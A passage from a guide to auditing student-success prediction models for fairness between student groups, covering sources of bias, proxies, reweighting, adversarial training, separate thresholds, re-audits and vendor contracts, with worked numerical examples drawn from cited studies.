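Models don't always predict worse for smaller groups. Cock, Saltini and colleagues, in *Investigation of behavioral Differences* (2024), trained models on students' clicks in two learning environments to predict who needed help. In a chemistry simulation, predictions were about as good for the 76 students from the smaller language area as for the 178 from the larger one. In a tug-of-war game that 1,746 pupils in two countries played, the F1 score was more than 0.1 higher for the country with 27% of the pupils. Some of that difference may reflect base rates, which affect F1, because 48% of pupils in the smaller group understood the game well, compared with 26% in the larger. The AUCs for the two countries hardly differed.

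Downes, a commentator on online learning, summarises a small study in which no model was consistently fair across three courses. According to the study, developers who blame the imbalance between groups may find that the unfairness persists after they balance the data.

### Features that mean different things

The same number in a student's record can predict grades well for one group and poorly for another. In a hypothetical example, a model predicts grades only from how often students log in to the course website. Many rural students have poor internet connections, so they log in once a week and download everything.

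| | Urban students | Of these, above average | Rural students | Of these, above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few logins | 40 | 12 (30%) | 70 | 36 (51%) |
| Many logins | 60 | 48 (80%) | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

The urban and rural groups are the same size and have the same base rate, and no data are missing. The model gives all 110 students with few logins a score of 0.44, their overall success rate, and flags them because the score is below the 0.5 threshold. It wrongly flags 20% of successful urban students and 60% of successful rural ones. The auditor can find the source in the first row, where 30% of urban students with few logins succeed, compared with 51% of rural ones.

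When a classifier has many features, the auditor can fit a separate model for each group and look for features whose effects differ greatly between groups. Small groups give unstable results, so refitting on several resamples is a useful check before attributing the gap to a feature.

Cock and colleagues found that students with the same level of understanding behaved differently depending on where they came from. Among those who understood the chemistry well, seven click patterns were more typical of the smaller language area and one was more typical of the larger. The game's model partly learned to recognise countries. Among pupils with the same understanding, 15 of the 16 outputs in one of its last layers differed between the countries. Within the larger country, none differed between pupils who needed help and those who didn't. Cock and colleagues call this signal bias, meaning that a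 model concentrates on the group with the most distinctive behaviour, whatever its size. They caution that their datasets are small and that the effect may not appear in large ones.

Similar differences may matter in online courses. *Bias in MOOC Completion Prediction* reports that usage patterns vary substantially between world regions, and that there was significant bias in predictions for learners from Middle and Western Africa.

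### Missing data

Missing values can create a gap if they are more common in one group. Suppose many transfer students have no admission test score on file, and the software fills each blank with the college average. Strong and weak transfer students then look alike on that feature, and the model will make more mistakes about them. The auditor should count the blanks in each feature by group and calculate error rates separately for students with and without missing values.

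Deleted records are harder to spot because they never reach the test set. Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025), in *Balancing Act*, studied students in Advanced Placement (AP) statistics, a college-level course taught in US high schools. They kept only the 215 students, from seven schools, who completed their surveys and at least two end-of-unit assignments and did not withdraw. As in the worked example, these criteria probably excluded some of the students who most needed help.

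If the college still has the deleted records, the auditor can score those students and report how many the classifier would have flagged in each group. Their final outcomes may be unknown, but a withdrawal in week eight is a clear enough sign of difficulty to check the classifier's predictions against.

### Change between training and test years

A model trained on earlier students may be wrong about later ones if grading, admissions or teaching has changed. Concept shift is a change in the relation between the features and the outcome. For example, a 3.5 school average might predict success less reliably after schools start marking more generously.

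Developers often enlarge a training set by adding more years of records. *When the Past Misleads* (2025) tests this practice on 12 years of records from 23 minority-serving community colleges in the US, with models that predict whether students will stay enrolled. Performance fell as the training window grew, and concept shift was a key reason. The models were less fair when the data for marginalised students had shifted differently from their peers' data. Adding old records can therefore harm a group even when it puts many more of that group's students in the training set.

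An auditor can retrain the model on a random sample of data from all terms and test it on the rest, with all of a student's rows in either the training set or the test set. If the gap mostly disappears, a change over time is the likely source. The auditor can then train on one early year and test on each later year to find when the gap appeared.

In the worked example, the share of positive labels was higher in the test term than in the training terms. A uniform rise across groups should have made the model's predicted probabilities slightly too low for everyone. But they were too high for non-URM students, so more generous grading alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Each group's base rate in each term would help settle this.

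### Predictions made too early

Some gaps arise because the college asks for a prediction before it knows much about the students. McConvey and colleagues built their classifier to predict at intake because colleges sort students into levels of support before any college grades exist. Vendors also often deliver scores at enrolment. Updating those scores mid-term may require an extra licence or manual work.

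In *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues predicted which of 2,457 first-year students at a private university in Japan would have a first-term grade average below 2.0. They used demographic data, school grades and tests from the first weeks. Because Japanese universities rarely record race or family income, the researchers defined at-risk students as those with at least two of four characteristics: being male, enrolling in one particular department, entering through sport or cultural talent, and coming from a low-ranked high school. Of the 315 at-risk students, 41.6% had low averages, compared with 15.9% of the rest.

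| Model | AUC, at-risk students | AUC, other students |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Boosted trees (XGB) | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The gap reversed when Yanagiura and colleagues used a random forest. They trust the other two models more, because the random forest's scores were badly calibrated for students outside the at-risk group. Still, the result is a reason to try a second algorithm before attributing a gap to the data. Their group definitions may also have lowered the at-risk AUC, because the model uses all four defining characteristics as features and so has less information for ranking students who share them.

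The calibration plots show the harm more clearly. Logistic regression underestimated the risk of at-risk students whose scores looked safe. These students had few visible problems besides their group membership, so a support programme would tend to overlook them.

The university also tested every new student on 33 non-academic skills, such as planning and teamwork. With logistic regression and boosted trees, adding these scores raised the AUC slightly for both groups but didn't close the gap. More data helps close the gap only if it helps distinguish struggling students from the others in the group with less accurate predictions.

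Cheng and colleagues tested whether it helps to wait before predicting which students will score below 3 out of 5 on the AP exam. They trained four models on background information alone, then again after the first assignment in November and after the second in December. The average gaps between racial groups were smallest after the first assignment, when all four fairness measures were under the tolerance of 0.20. They conclude that this was the best time to identify these students.

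The evidence for that is thin. Balanced accuracy was between 57% and 60% at all three points, and guessing would get 50%. After the first assignment, the models found only 32% of the students who went on to do badly, a smaller share than at the other two points. When a model finds few students in every group, the largest possible gap between groups is smaller. Only 11.6% of the students were neither White nor Asian, or about six in a test set of 54.

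Cheng and colleagues also copied records of underrepresented students until the racial groups were the same size. Accuracy rose sharply, but the gap in the share of students flagged grew significantly at all three points. The rise in accuracy may be partly spurious, because they seem to have made the copies before splitting the data, which would put some students in both the training set and the test set. An auditor can avoid this overlap by copying records only within the training set.

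A college with records from several points in a programme could instead follow the design of *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024), which compares predictions made at different times during enrolment. The study also examines whether the useful predictors differ for groups such as first-generation and low-income students.

### Protected attributes as inputs

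If a model works badly for one group, a developer might add a column marking membership in that group so the model can learn a separate pattern for it. Researchers disagree about whether to do this.

Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (2021), compared dropout models with and without protected attributes. Including them made no significant difference to overall performance, performance for disadvantaged students or the fairness metrics. Yu and colleagues still favour including them. They argue that attributes such as race carry information about structural inequality that exposes some students to worse conditions, and that the small effect they saw compensated rather than segregated. They also argue that leaving the attributes out can be "construed as subscribing to a 'colorblind' ideology" that preserves existing inequality.

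Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues reply in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (2023) that these attributes should be used to check a model, not to make its predictions. A school can raise a student's attendance but can't change her race or, usually, her family's housing. A risk score based on such facts gives staff little guidance on what to do, and it may barely move when the student improves. It can also reinforce bias, since the model learns how past students from her group were treated. Their proposal isn't colour-blind in the sense that Yu and colleagues criticise, because the auditor still compares every error rate by race.

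Baker and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether demographic features improve accuracy. They cite a 2018 study by Kleinberg and others, in which race substantially improved predictions of college grades, and a 2020 study by Yu and others, in which demographic features made predictions of course grades substantially worse. The second study had many more non-demographic features, so the demographic ones may have added little. Similarly, in tests on four public datasets for predicting at-risk students, removing demographic features did not usually lower performance, even though the models put weight on those features when they were included.

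Commercial products also differ in how they use demographic data. Baker and colleagues report that PowerSchool uses it to predict which students are at risk, whereas BrightBytes and Infinite Campus use it only for validation.

Whether adding a column helps also depends on what the prediction is for. In the login example, a model given each student's rural status scores rural students with few logins at 0.51 instead of 0.44, so it no longer flags any rural student. Accuracy for rural students rises from 58% to 60%. The change would be welcome for an honours section, since no successful rural student would miss out. But a support programme would miss all 40 struggling rural students, compared with six under the old model. Logins are too weak a predictor for these students, and the college needs a better feature, such as an early quiz.

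An auditor who can retrain the model should build both versions and compare the error rates for each group. Counting the students whose prediction changes also helps. Random forests give slightly different predictions each time they are trained, so the auditor should first retrain the same version with a new random seed and see how many predictions change from the seed alone.

### Proxies

Deleting a protected attribute doesn't remove its influence if other features, called proxies, carry the same information. McConvey and colleagues give postal code, first language and funding source as examples. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that ordinary characteristics in a risk profile for student grants stood in for a non-European migration background.

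The usual test is to train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features. Jeong and colleagues did this with their high school data. Their model was right 71% of the time, compared with 66% for always predicting "White or Asian". The five most predictive features were first language, one parent's marital status, family income, and the other parent's education and occupation. The researchers retrained the grade model without these five features, then without any socioeconomic or parent features.

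| Features in the model | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in successful students wrongly flagged | Accuracy, White and Asian | Accuracy, Black, Hispanic and Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 52 | 12.8 points | 16.2 points | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Without the five most revealing | 7.4 points | 11.0 points | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Without any socioeconomic or parent features | 5.8 points | 8.6 points | 70.8% | 71.2% |

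Removing five features barely reduced accuracy and cut the gaps by roughly a third or more. Removing the rest narrowed the gaps further, but by less, and lowered accuracy by about four points. More than half of the gap in wrong flags still remained, presumably because earlier maths results also differ between the groups.

Some features related to race also carry real information about which students need help, so an auditor shouldn't treat them all as proxies to delete. A student's earlier maths courses may depend on her family's income and race, which affect the school she could attend, but the courses also affect how ready she is for statistics. One test is whether a feature still predicts grades among students of the same group. If it doesn't, it was probably useful only as a stand-in for the group, and the model can do without it. Features such as postal code often fall in between, because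 they reflect income within a racial group as well as race.

### Causes outside the data

These checks can show which part of the data or the model produces a gap, but not why the students' records differ. When Jeong and colleagues removed family income from the model, the gap shrank, so they learned that the model had been using income. They could not tell whether income itself, school funding or teachers' expectations had held some students back.

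An auditor can't add up the effects of separate checks. Matching the base rates removed about a quarter of the gap in false positive rates, and deleting the five features removed about 40%. Together, the two changes may not explain two-thirds of the gap, because family income is probably related to both. Applying them at once would show their joint effect.

Measures of feature importance need the same care. Yanagiura and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature raises or lowers each student's prediction. In their model, being male and having better interpersonal skills both raised the predicted risk of a low average. They doubt that either causes low grades. Athletes, for instance, may have strong interpersonal skills but spend so much time training that their grades suffer, and the data didn't record training time.

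Yu and colleagues suggest testing how a prediction would change if a student's protected attribute were different and everything else stayed the same. This test is easy to run by editing one column, but it detects only direct use of that column, so a model that relies on postal code instead would pass. If the student's race had been different, they might also have grown up in another neighbourhood and attended another school, and nobody can say with confidence what their record would then contain.

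A college has to look beyond the classifier to learn about causes outside the data. In the login example, it could ask rural students why they log in so rarely. If they blame their internet connections, it could lend mobile hotspots to a random half of them and compare the two halves' grades at the end of term.

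## Adjusting the classifier and auditing it again

A college that finds a real gap, and knows roughly where it comes from, can try to narrow it by adjusting the classifier. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) groups the methods by whether they change the training data, how the model learns from the data, or the trained model's outputs. A college that bought a closed product can usually change only the outputs. All of these methods move errors between students as well as removing some, so the adjusted classifier needs its own full audit.

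### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting makes some students' records count for more during training. The usual formula gives every student in group g with outcome y the same weight:

weight = (share of students in g × share with outcome y) ÷ share who are in g and have outcome y

The numerator is the share the college would see if grades were unrelated to group. Here are the weights for 1,000 students, using the proportions estimated in the worked example.

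| | Students | Students if grades and group were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM, above average | 129 | 153 | 1.19 |
| URM, below average | 101 | 77 | 0.76 |
| Non-URM, above average | 537 | 513 | 0.96 |
| Non-URM, below average | 233 | 257 | 1.10 |

In the weighted data, both groups have a success rate of 66.6%, so group membership alone no longer predicts a grade. If the features reveal each student's group and the original scores were accurate, weighting multiplies a URM student's odds of success by 1.19 ÷ 0.76, or about 1.56, so a score of 0.50 becomes 0.61. A non-URM student's score of 0.50 becomes 0.46. In that case, the college could get nearly the same predictions by keeping the old model and using a threshold of 0.39 for URM students and 0.54 for the others.

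So reweighting mostly moves a whole group's scores up or down without changing the order of students within the group. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited neural networks that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Reweighting left ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, essentially unchanged in every version that kept its accuracy. This may be because ABROCA measures ranking within groups, so shifting a whole group's scores would not change it.

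Other evidence on reweighting is mixed. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues tested it on a national US sample, using a random forest that predicted whether students would earn a bachelor's degree. Reweighting barely reduced the racial gaps. The researchers concluded that a shortage of successful students from disadvantaged groups in the training data was not a key source of the bias. Reweighting worked better with simpler models such as logistic regression.

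Lin and Stinar (2026) compared reweighting with three other ways of adjusting the data in *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation*. Feature repair replaces each value with the one at the same percentile of a common distribution, so a woman whose prior grades are at the 60th percentile among women gets the same value as a man at the 60th percentile among men. SMOTE creates artificial records for the rarer outcome by interpolating between similar real students. FAIR-SMOTE does the same but balances genders as well as outcomes. The table gives the size of the gender gap in positive predictions, in percentage points, followed by the model's AUC.

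| Course data | Unadjusted | Reweighting | Feature repair | SMOTE | FAIR-SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, 714 students | 5, 0.63 | 6, 0.70 | 4, 0.89 | 5, 0.68 | 7, 0.71 |
| Portuguese, 649 students | 9, 0.63 | 1, 0.63 | 7, 0.55 | 14, 0.65 | 10, 0.58 |
| Maths, 395 students | 27, 0.58 | 4, 0.61 | 2, 0.44 | 32, 0.63 | 24, 0.64 |
| Mixed courses, 145 students | 3, 0.77 | 4, 0.60 | 5, 0.79 | 23, 0.51 | 3, 0.53 |

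Reweighting did well where the gaps were largest, in maths and Portuguese. SMOTE widened the gap in three of the four datasets. Feature repair produced the smallest gap in maths, but the small gap isn't useful because the AUC of 0.44 is worse than guessing. Feature repair's AUC of 0.89 in physics is hard to believe, because a method that removes information from the features shouldn't improve predictions that much. The smallest dataset has only 58 women, 15 of whom passed, so chance could explain much of its last row.

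Lin and Stinar also measured how much each method changed the distributions of the features. Methods that changed the data more did not reduce the gaps more, so a college has no reason to assume that a drastic change to its records will work better than a mild one.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to stop a model from using group membership, including through proxies. It is used mainly in neural networks, which turn a student's record into a list of internal numbers and then predict the grade from those numbers.

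1. The developer adds a second, smaller model, the adversary, which tries to guess the student's group from the same internal numbers.
2. Training improves the adversary's guesses.
3. At the same time, training adjusts the main model to predict grades well and make the adversary's guesses fail.

The main model's total penalty is its grade error minus α times the adversary's error (measured by log loss), where α sets how much weight the model gives to hiding students' group membership. In an invented example, 23% of students belong to the smaller group, so an adversary with no useful information can't get its log loss below about 0.54. Version A of the model predicts grades better than version B, but version B hides the group almost completely.

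| | Grade error | Adversary's error | Total penalty, α = 0.1 | Total penalty, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.480 | 0.320 |
| Version B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.487 | 0.275 |

Training would select version A if α were 0.1 and version B if it were 0.5. The developer has to choose α, which determines how much accuracy the model loses.

Jiang and Pardos applied this method to grade prediction in 2021, using 1.97 million enrolments by 82,309 Berkeley undergraduates. Their network processed each student's courses and grades semester by semester, and they trained the adversary to predict the student's race. They trained on terms up to summer 2018 and tested on fall 2019. They measured fairness as the gap between the best-served and worst-served of seven racial groups.

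| Range across groups, in points | Unadjusted | Adversarial | Weighted by graduation rate | Equal weight for each race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 9.8 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| False positive rate | 10.3 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Accuracy | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 |

Adversarial learning gave the narrowest ranges across student groups and lowered overall accuracy by 0.05 points. The paper's abstract calls these "by far the fairest results", but the range in true positive rates shrank by only a third of a point, and successful Chicano and Latino students were still about nine points less likely than White students to get a positive prediction. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so some of these differences may be noise.

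Dang and colleagues found even less improvement. At full strength, their adversary could predict students' groups no better than chance, so the main model had successfully hidden them. ABROCA still did not improve in any version that kept its accuracy, including those at intermediate strengths. Hiding a student's group from the model doesn't give it any new information about the students it predicts badly.

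Exponentiated gradient reduction, another training method, retrains the model repeatedly, with new weights each time, to bring the gap in a chosen fairness metric under a limit. It was the most effective of the four methods in *Inside the Black Box*, where it narrowed but did not close the gaps for Black and Hispanic students on all four fairness measures. Most of the methods reduced accuracy by one or two points, but the meta fair classifier, also a training method, raised it by 10 to 17 points. A fairness requirement only limits the models a developer can choose from, so it is worth checking the code before relying on an increase that large.

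To use these methods, the researchers also had to merge students into a privileged and an unprivileged group. Feature repair narrowed the gaps for Black students but only partly reduced the model's bias in favour of Asian students. An audit of the two merged groups would not have found this difference.

### Equal performance or priority for underserved groups

So far, a fair adjustment has meant one that brings groups closer together. Jiang and Pardos also tried giving priority to groups the university has served badly, an aim they call equity. They weighted each racial group by one minus its six-year graduation rate, so a group with a 70% graduation rate would get a weight of 0.3 and one with a 90% rate would get 0.1.

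The weighted model correctly identified 80.0% of African American students who ended below the A range, up from 78.6%, while the true positive rate fell by half a point. The ranges across groups stayed the same or widened slightly. The weighted model therefore does not perform more equally across groups, but a university that wants to find more struggling African American students might still prefer it.

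The results for the smallest groups rest on very few enrolments. The published rates for Native American students are consistent with a test set of 300 enrolments, and weighting by graduation rate increased the number of correct predictions by one. Giving each race an equal total weight raised accuracy for Pacific Islanders from 77.0% to 80.4%, which the paper calls a noticeable improvement. Those rates are consistent with 148 enrolments, so the gain is five correct predictions. Equal weighting also lowered accuracy for every other group. Training a separate model for each race gave worse results for every group.

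They also took the simpler step of weighting the records by grade, so that rarer grades counted for more, in all the models in the table above. On average, this raised the share of below-A students that the models identified from 73.1% to 74.9% and lowered the true positive rate from 80.1% to 78.4%. Identifying more of these students is useful for a support programme, although a college could probably get much the same result by raising the threshold.

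### Separate thresholds in the worked example

Changing the outputs is the easiest option because it needs only scores and group labels, plus past outcomes to set the cutoffs. To give two groups the same true positive rate, the developer picks a target, say 76%. In a group with 150 successful students, 76% is 114 students, so the group's threshold is the 114th-highest score among those 150. The developer then sets the other group's threshold the same way, using the same target.

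In *Evaluation of Fairness Trade-offs in Predicting Student Success*, Lee and Kizilcec lowered the threshold from 0.50 to 0.46 for URM students and raised it to 0.59 for other students. The false positive rates below come from the same calculation as before.

| | URM, before | URM, after | Non-URM, before | Non-URM, after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.649 | 0.761 | 0.851 | 0.762 | 0.202 | 0.001 |
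| Positive prediction rate | 0.473 | 0.556 | 0.754 | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.770 | 0.767 | 0.787 | 0.835 | 0.017 | 0.068 |
| False positive rate | 0.248 | 0.295 | 0.531 | 0.346 | 0.283 | 0.051 |
| Accuracy | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.729 | 0.040 | 0.007 |

The adjustment eliminated the gap in true positive rates but widened the gap in precision from under two points to nearly seven, which was unavoidable because the groups' base rates differ. Lee and Kizilcec consider this a reasonable trade-off because precision rose for non-URM students and hardly changed for URM students.

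The effect on students depends on the use. Here are the results for 1,000 students, of whom about 230 are URM.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful students flagged | 125 | 159 |
| Struggling students not flagged | 149 | 111 |
| All students flagged | 311 | 382 |

For an honours section, the adjustment did overall harm because it would invite an additional 14 successful URM students but withdraw invitations from 48 successful non-URM students. Lee and Kizilcec don't explain why they equalized the groups' true positive rates near 76%. They could have left the non-URM threshold at 0.50 and lowered the URM threshold until its true positive rate reached 85%. That would have closed the gap without withdrawing anyone's invitation, though more URM students would have accepted an invitation and then struggled.

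For a support programme, the same thresholds look better. They would find 38 more struggling students but require calling 71 more students. All of the improvement is among non-URM students. The classifier would miss about five more struggling URM students than before.

Adjusting for gender, with thresholds of 0.48 for men and 0.58 for women, closed the gap in true positive rates equally well. But the false positive rate for women fell from 50% to 36%, while the rate for men rose slightly, from 41% to 42%. The adjusted classifier therefore misses struggling men more often than struggling women, reversing the original pattern.

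Lee and Kizilcec also chose the thresholds on the test set and then measured the gap on the same students. A gap of 0.1 points is therefore nearly guaranteed and shows only that they solved for the thresholds correctly. The test set has about 150 successful URM rows, so the thresholds partly fit chance variation in that term's data. Even if the next term's students were just like these, the gap would typically be about four points in either direction and would exceed ten points roughly one time in 15.

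They could have avoided this by holding back a second set of records, such as Fall 2018, to choose the thresholds. With a random forest, the developer doesn't need to hold back more records. Each tree is trained without some of the records, so the developer can score each record using only the trees that weren't trained on it, then choose thresholds from those scores.

### When equal scores lead to different decisions

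Lee and Kizilcec raise the objection that their method's separate thresholds hold some students to a stricter standard because of their group. Under the adjusted thresholds, a URM student who scores 0.55 is predicted to be above average, while a non-URM student with the same score is flagged. An honours programme would therefore invite only the URM student, and a support programme would contact only the non-URM student.

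The objection is strongest if a score of 0.55 means the same chance of success for both students, which may not be true in the worked example. Among the students whose predictions changed, the URM students had lower scores than the others but did well more often. This suggests that the shared threshold of 0.50 was already stricter for URM students, and that the separate thresholds partly corrected this.

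But if the scores are wrong, it is better to correct them. A developer can recalibrate them, replacing each score with the success rate of past students in the same group who had similar scores, and then use one threshold for everyone. Students with the same estimated chance of success then get the same treatment. Recalibration still uses each student's group, and it works badly for small groups. Any gap that remains comes from real differences in the records or the grades. A college that sets separate thresholds to close that gap is choosing to treat students with equal chances differently. It might have a good reason, such as evidence that instructors mark one group harshly, but it should say so openly.

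Separate thresholds can also conflict when a student belongs to more than one group. A URM woman who scores 0.52 is predicted above average under the racial threshold of 0.46 and flagged under the women's threshold of 0.58. Lee and Kizilcec adjusted for race and gender separately, so they didn't establish which prediction she would get.

McConvey and colleagues note that Canadian human rights frameworks allow institutions to use demographic data to promote equity. In the United States, treating students differently by race carries much more legal risk, so a college there should get legal advice before doing so. Gándara and colleagues did not study output adjustments, partly because changing a finished prediction is more controversial and they thought schools were less likely to do it.

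### Six output adjustments at an Ontario college

The 2026 study of the Ontario college by McConvey and colleagues is the fullest test of output adjustments so far. The researchers could not alter the vendor's system, so they trained a stand-in of the same general type on 84,274 of their 168,550 student records and treated it as a closed product. They used 42,138 records to calibrate the scores and choose each method's settings, then tested those fixed settings on the remaining 42,138.

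| Method | What it does | Predictions changed for gender | Predictions changed for residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Tunes one shared threshold to balance fairness against accuracy | 942 | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Refits the scores separately for each group | 0 | 0 |
| Reject option | Changes predictions with scores from 0.4 to 0.6 according to the student's group | 1,688 | 1,141 |
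| Modification with bias scores (MBS) | Reverses the predictions it rates as most biased until the gap is small enough | 4,842 | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | Replaces predictions for one group that seem to depend on membership | 0 | 706 |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction (GBCP) | Sets each group's threshold so that about half its students get positive predictions | 14,329 | 15,485 |

Decoupled classifiers changed nothing for gender or residency, and GetFair changed little. A single threshold can't do much to reduce gaps between groups with different base rates.

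MBS cut the gender gap in true positive rates from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3 by predicting success for almost everyone. The share of struggling students whom the classifier failed to flag rose from 56.1% to 83.7% among women and from 40.6% to 73.4% among men. The published rates can be used to estimate roughly how many students' predictions changed.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Successful students no longer flagged | 520 | 940 |
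| Struggling students no longer flagged | 1,250 | 2,140 |

About 70% of the students the adjustment took off the list needed to be on it. But the gender gap in false positive rates also narrowed, from 15.5 points to 10.3, so a report that gave only the gaps would show improvement on both parts of equalized odds. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the reported metrics converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

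Reject option and bias mitigation failed in a different way. Both require someone to specify the disadvantaged group, and this study's versions used the smallest group. International students are the smaller residency group, but they already got positive predictions more often than domestic students (91.6% against 75.6%), and both methods gave them still more. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The share of struggling international students it failed to flag rose from 56.3% to 77.3%, so nearly 600 more of them would get no call from an advisor.

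The researchers then reran both methods, defining the disadvantaged group as the one with fewer positive predictions. Reject option now narrowed the residency gap in positive predictions from 16.1 points to 8.6, but it missed 49.9% of struggling domestic students, up from 43.8%. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because its other settings worked only for a minority group.

More fundamentally, both methods treat a positive prediction as the benefit. In a support programme, students benefit from being flagged, and by that measure struggling international students were the worse-served group from the start. A college should check which prediction the software counts as favourable before it runs any correction of this kind.

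GBCP gave the main groups nearly equal shares of positive predictions (44–50%) and missed only about 12% of struggling women and men. But it flagged about half of all students, including 41% of the women who went on to succeed. A college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisors would have about 100 flagged students per advisor in the first weeks of term. It could email that many students but could not offer them all meetings.

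The stand-in's exact error rates probably wouldn't carry over to a real vendor's system, but the mistaken assumption about small groups would, because it is part of how the researchers implemented the methods and doesn't depend on the model.

### What the adjustments cost in accuracy

Some adjustments barely reduce accuracy. Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, predicted which of 25,690 Open University students would pass a course. They tried reweighting, feature repair, deleting the protected attribute, and calibrated equalized odds, which changes the predicted probabilities to match error rates between groups. For gender, balanced accuracy stayed near 0.78 with all four. For age, deprivation and disability, calibrated equalized odds reduced accuracy and had wider gaps in true positive rates than the other methods.

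Opoku and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between accuracy and fairness is not inevitable. That seems right for the data methods they tested, but the accuracy figures need some caution. In the published results, the unadjusted model identified 79% of students who passed and 70% of those who failed, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.745, not 0.78.

Adjusting a classifier can also make it much less accurate. In *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models* (2022), Stinar and Bosch tested four methods on results from Texas's state school tests and reported that fairness improved by 22% on average. Their unadjusted models were already weak, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.62. The adjusted models had AUCs between 0.38 and 0.53, so none ranked students much better than guessing. They warn that students who need help may then not get it.

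Correction is also riskier for small groups, because their gaps are estimated less precisely. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) studied a related problem, correcting models that predict how much a treatment helps each group. Correcting every group by its full estimated bias worked best for the largest group but made the bias worse for smaller ones. The remedy is to correct less when the estimate is noisy, for example by multiplying the correction by gap² ÷ (gap² + standard error²). A measured gap of six points with a standard error of nine would then get 31% of the full correction, while the same gap with a standard error of one would get 97%.

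### The re-audit

1. Before adjusting anything, write down the metric to improve, the gap the college can tolerate, and the most students that staff can help. For a support programme, the metric will usually be the false positive rate.
2. Divide the records into three parts, one to train the model, one to choose the adjustment's settings, and one for the final test. Keep all of a student's rows in the same part, and use the latest term for the test.
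3. Try as many adjustments as necessary on the second part, and pick one. Run only that one on the test records. If the college tests ten versions and keeps the best, luck will make the winner look better than it is.
4. Fill in each group's confusion matrix before and after the adjustment. Then count the students whose predictions changed, by group and by how they actually did, as in the table for MBS.
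5. Calculate the same figures for groups that the adjustment ignored. If it equalized rates by race, check gender, and check women and men within each racial group.
6. Compare the adjusted classifier with the original one at a shared threshold that flags the same number of students. In the worked example, part of the improvement for struggling students came simply from flagging 71 more people in every 1,000.
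7. Put an interval around the change in each gap. Draw bootstrap samples of students, and calculate the gap for both versions on each sample, since both made predictions about the same people.
8. Check each group's AUC, and draw new calibration plots if staff will see the scores.
9. Reject the adjustment if it narrows the gap mainly by making predictions worse for the better-served group, or if it flags more students than staff can help. If no version passes, keep the original classifier and publish its gap, or stop using it for that decision.

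## Auditing a system that is already in use

When a vendor owns the classifier, an auditor usually can't retrain it to find out where a gap between student groups comes from. If the system has been running for some time, staff have also been helping flagged students, which has changed some of the grades the auditor needs to judge the predictions.

### What a college can see of a vendor's model

Staff at the Ontario college that McConvey and colleagues studied could see little of how the vendor's software prepared the data and couldn't change the algorithms it selected. They could improve the model only by adding new features. Most customers are probably in a similar position.

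| | What the college usually has | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | The score or risk level for each student | Calculate every group metric, draw ROC curves and check calibration, if the college has saved the scores |
| Features | Its own student data, but not which features the model uses | Compare error rates for complete and incomplete records, but not trace a gap to one feature |
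| Outcome definition | Often only a label such as "at risk" | Judge the scores against the college's own label, which may differ from the vendor's |
| Training data | Nothing | Guess whether a group was rare in it |
| Grades and group records | Everything in its own files | Fill in a confusion matrix for each group |

An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion by testing a model against an outcome it wasn't trained to predict. If a vendor trained its model to predict graduation and a college uses it to find students who need tutoring in a course, poor calibration against course grades shows that the college is using the model for a different purpose, not that the model is faulty.

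A college should save each score on the day it arrives, along with the date, the threshold and the model version. Otherwise the vendor may overwrite the score with a newer one before the grades come in. For *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) had detailed records from an advising trial at Georgia State University, but not the risk predictions advisors saw or the details of the model.

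Some products show staff only a colour or a risk level, such as low, medium or high. An auditor can still treat each boundary between levels as a threshold. With three levels, this gives two points on each group's ROC curve instead of the whole curve.

### What the contract should secure

McConvey and colleagues recommend that contracts set fairness thresholds, require vendors to disclose the demographics of their training data and their decisions about features, and provide for regular audits that student representatives can see. They also recommend remedies for gaps above the agreed threshold and a right to have the model retrained when the college's circumstances change.

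1. The college receives a file of every student's score, with dates and model versions, and may keep it after the contract ends.
2. The vendor states in writing which outcome the model predicts, which features it uses, and which years, institutions and student groups supplied the training data.
3. Before an update, the vendor scores the same students with the old and new versions so that the college can compare the two.
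4. The auditor gets a test account for submitting invented records. Changing one field at a time, such as postal code, shows how much it moves the score.
5. The contract names the metric and the largest acceptable gap, and lets the college leave without a penalty if the vendor can't correct a larger one.
6. The college may publish its audit results.

The fifth item needs the most care because a vendor can meet a limit on the gap in error rates between groups by making predictions worse for the better-served group. The contract should therefore also set a maximum error rate for every group.

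McConvey and colleagues doubt how much colleges can achieve through contracts with vendors. Many institutions can't evaluate a vendor's fairness claims, and a single college has little bargaining power in a concentrated market. Even a formal right to audit often achieves little if the vendor doesn't cooperate. Several colleges negotiating together might get better terms. Agencies also acquire AI features through cheap subscriptions, donations and updates to existing software, which may not trigger a review. A college should therefore start by listing every product that gives staff a score for a student.

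### When the group records are missing

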